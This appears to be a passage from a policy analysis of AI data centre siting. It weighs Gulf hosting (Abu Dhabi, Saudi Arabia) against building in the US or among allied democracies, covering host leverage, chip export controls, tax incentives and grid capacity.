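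Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan, while the Gulf's planned share of AI data centre capacity is much smaller. Abu Dhabi's full 5 GW campus would be under 5 percent of the more than 100 GW that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to need in 2030, and only the first gigawatt has a forecast completion date. Adding Humain's target of 1.9 GW brings the total to about 7 percent. The Middle East Institute, which favours building in the Gulf, estimated before the war that the region could take 5 to 10 percent of new AI chips over the next decade.

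The Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Al Swaha, gave a much higher figure, saying the kingdom was developing more than 14 GW with private companies, according to Gulf News' *Compute, capital, customers* (2026). Together with Abu Dhabi, that would be almost a fifth of the 2030 forecast. But he gave no completion date, and 14 GW is about as much as JLL counts under construction or planned in the whole Middle East. Humain's agreement with Nvidia, which does have a date, covers 84 MW.

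Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a small share of compute can give a host leverage. They compare compute with oil, where OPEC members can do damage by withholding a small part of world supply. They think a single-digit percentage would probably be enough if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline.

This works if buyers cannot quickly use less or go elsewhere. If they cut their use by 2 percent for every 10 percent rise in price, a 5 percent shortfall would push prices up by about 25 percent. Nobody knows how buyers of compute would react, but developers already short of chips would probably pay a lot to keep their services running.

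Spare capacity would weaken the effect. If owners kept their chips busy 70 percent of the time, as in the Carnegie model, about 30 of the 100 GW would be idle on average in 2030, six times the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Some of that would be reserved for busy hours or in the wrong place, but many customers could move to the rest. The small-share argument is therefore much stronger in a chip shortage than in a glut.

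A site's share of the world's computing power also understates how much one company might depend on it. A developer with 5 GW in total that put 1 GW in Abu Dhabi would have a fifth of its computing power there, even if the site held only 1 percent of the world's. For OpenAI, the main tenant of the first phase, the share of its own computing power matters more.

Compute also differs from oil in a way that favours the owner, because unused chip time can't be sold later, whereas an oil producer that stops pumping can sell the same oil next year. At the Carnegie model's initial rental prices, 5 GW would earn about $10 billion a month. American companies would lose most of that in a shutdown, but G42 would lose its share too. Washington could respond by stopping chip deliveries or freezing the UAE's large investments in the United States.

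A host is more likely to use smaller forms of pressure, such as raising electricity prices, delaying permits for the next building or giving its own customers priority. Just Security expects the UAE's growing role to increase its influence over American AI policy. American companies with billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi would have their own reasons to lobby for good relations, even if the UAE made no threats.

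### What host countries get, and what stays foreign

Potential host countries face a different kind of dependence. Without their own compute, they rely on foreign providers, who could raise prices or cut off access in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil. They also expect AI to move income from wages to company profits, which could shrink the tax base of countries where no AI company pays tax. A local data centre would give those countries a source of tax revenue.

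Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's tax holiday could save the owner of an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, at India's expense. That is about as much as an American site would gain by opening a year earlier. They consider tax breaks that last for decades unwise because AI may change economies so much in that time.

Even a host that controlled a data centre would still get its chips, models and updates from abroad, as with Microsoft's data centre in Kenya. If the developer stopped sending updates, the data centre would still work, but its model would age, and within a few years it would need new chips as well. Open-weight models would reduce the dependence on updates, but not on chips.

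Hosting other governments' data can also help countries attract investment, gather enough demand to pay for larger sites and strengthen ties with their clients, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty*. But hosts take on political and legal risks, for instance if a client's enemies regard the site as a target. The institute therefore thinks countries need credible safeguards and capable institutions before they become hosts.

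### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build data centres with a loose group of democracies. Together, these countries would have more electricity and capital than the United States alone, and losing one site would matter less. Voters might accept data centres more readily if several countries shared the burden. If Washington does not organise such a group, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect other countries to make their own arrangements, as France has done with the UAE.

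They also think powerful AI is safer in democracies. Authoritarian governments tend to punish bad news, which contributed to disasters such as Chernobyl, and a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They say they want to change who is ahead without speeding up the overall build-out.

That argument is about who develops AI and applies less directly to who hosts it. An OpenAI model hosted in Abu Dhabi is still OpenAI's, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect hosts to have a substantial say over safety tests and permitted uses. The concern is greater when a host trains its own frontier models, as G42 would like to do.

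The coalition also has less electricity available for data centres than its total generation suggests. India generates a lot of power but has little to spare, and Norway stopped reserving grid capacity for data centres in November 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and rules that make developers pay to keep their place in the grid queue. Industry insiders told them that developers drop two-thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay.

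They suggest that governments approve allied investments faster, recognise each other's safety tests and give members easier access to chips. They would negotiate the chip rules with allies, whereas the Biden administration imposed its tiers. A negotiated system might last longer, but it would take time to agree on, and the group would have to decide what to do about members that rent chips to Chinese companies.

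### Close ties with the Gulf

A Middle East Institute paper recommends building data centres in the United States, in allied countries and in the Gulf at the same time. It argues that American alliances with countries such as Canada and Norway are strong enough to survive some data centres going elsewhere. American influence in the Gulf is less secure, and China would gain if the United States stayed away. The Trump administration also wants American technology to become the world's standard.

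The strength of this argument depends on whether China could replace America as a supplier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip output was only 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and will be 1 to 2 percent in 2026. The Middle East Institute agrees that China cannot yet supply gigawatt-scale data centres. The Gulf states therefore have no good alternative to American chips today, and Washington could ask for a lot in return.

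The institute's paper reaches the opposite conclusion and recommends moving quickly, because China may close the gap within a few years. Huawei opened a data centre in Riyadh in 2023, and smaller customers may accept weaker chips at a low price. But owners must replace their chips every few years, so an early American lead would not by itself keep the Gulf from buying Chinese hardware in the 2030s, though software and long contracts might.

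CSIS calls the UAE a "swing state" in the competition with China and sees G42's removal of its Huawei equipment as some evidence that American conditions work. It finds it odd that China did not complain publicly, as it has when other countries took similar steps, and wonders whether China and the UAE had a quiet understanding. The silence is weak evidence of this, because Beijing may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a defeat. CSIS advises Washington to support Microsoft's projects but to be cautious about endorsing the UAE's wider ambitions.

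New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposes putting trackers on chips and basing future export volumes on the number of suspected diversions. This would reward good behaviour, but it depends on detecting diversions and being able to adjust export volumes. Under the July 2026 rule, the United States gave up much of its control over G42's volumes.

The war has cast doubt on the Gulf's reliability, which was part of the case for hosting data centres there. A Middle East Institute assessment written before the strikes described the region as a reliable, long-term extension of American AI. The Gulf still has its gas and money.

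### Warnings against looser controls

The Just Security article accepts that the Gulf has cheap energy and that officials may have wanted to draw a "swing state" closer. But it argues that in the July rule Washington gave up its leverage for little in return.

They also expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. Qatar received approval for 300,000 chips four months later but still needs licences, so the prediction has only partly come true.

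Easier access may not tie the Gulf to American AI either. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets these deals as an attempt to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. The Paris site will probably still use American chips, so the UAE is diversifying its models more than its hardware.

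Tight controls also slow licensing and, according to G42, drive customers to less regulated rivals. Now that the November rule limits Chinese customers' remote access, the remaining disagreement is mainly over how much inspection, investment and distance from China the United States should require in return for each shipment.

### Building mainly at home

A data centre in Texas has no foreign host that could search, tax or threaten to close it, and Iranian drones cannot reach it. American projects are also among the fastest to open. CSIS adds that if AI reaches human-level intelligence, the United States should be careful not to move its advantage abroad too quickly.

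Some of the Carnegie paper's evidence suggests that the grid has more room than the connection queues imply, which weakens the usual objection that electricity is short. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 GW of new data centres if these cut their use of grid power 1 percent of the time. Batteries, on-site generators or a pause in training could cover those hours, which total less than 90 a year.

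Texas already lets new power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are complete, provided they reduce output when lines are full. Connecting a plant there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. The United States also added nearly 40 GW of solar capacity in 2024. US solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output, so this is equivalent to roughly 10 GW of continuous power, a fifth of what the country added between 2000 and 2023.

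These figures make it more plausible, but not certain, that the United States could house most of the growth. The 110 GW is shared with Europe, solar farms need storage to serve a data centre at night, and a flexible grid doesn't help in states that ban construction.

Building data centres in the United States also shifts the dependence to the foreign countries that use them. A government whose hospitals and armed forces used AI hosted in Texas would have to trust Washington as much as Washington would have to trust Abu Dhabi to host American data centres. Some governments would refuse however much electricity the United States adds, and data-residency laws already give them a way to do so.
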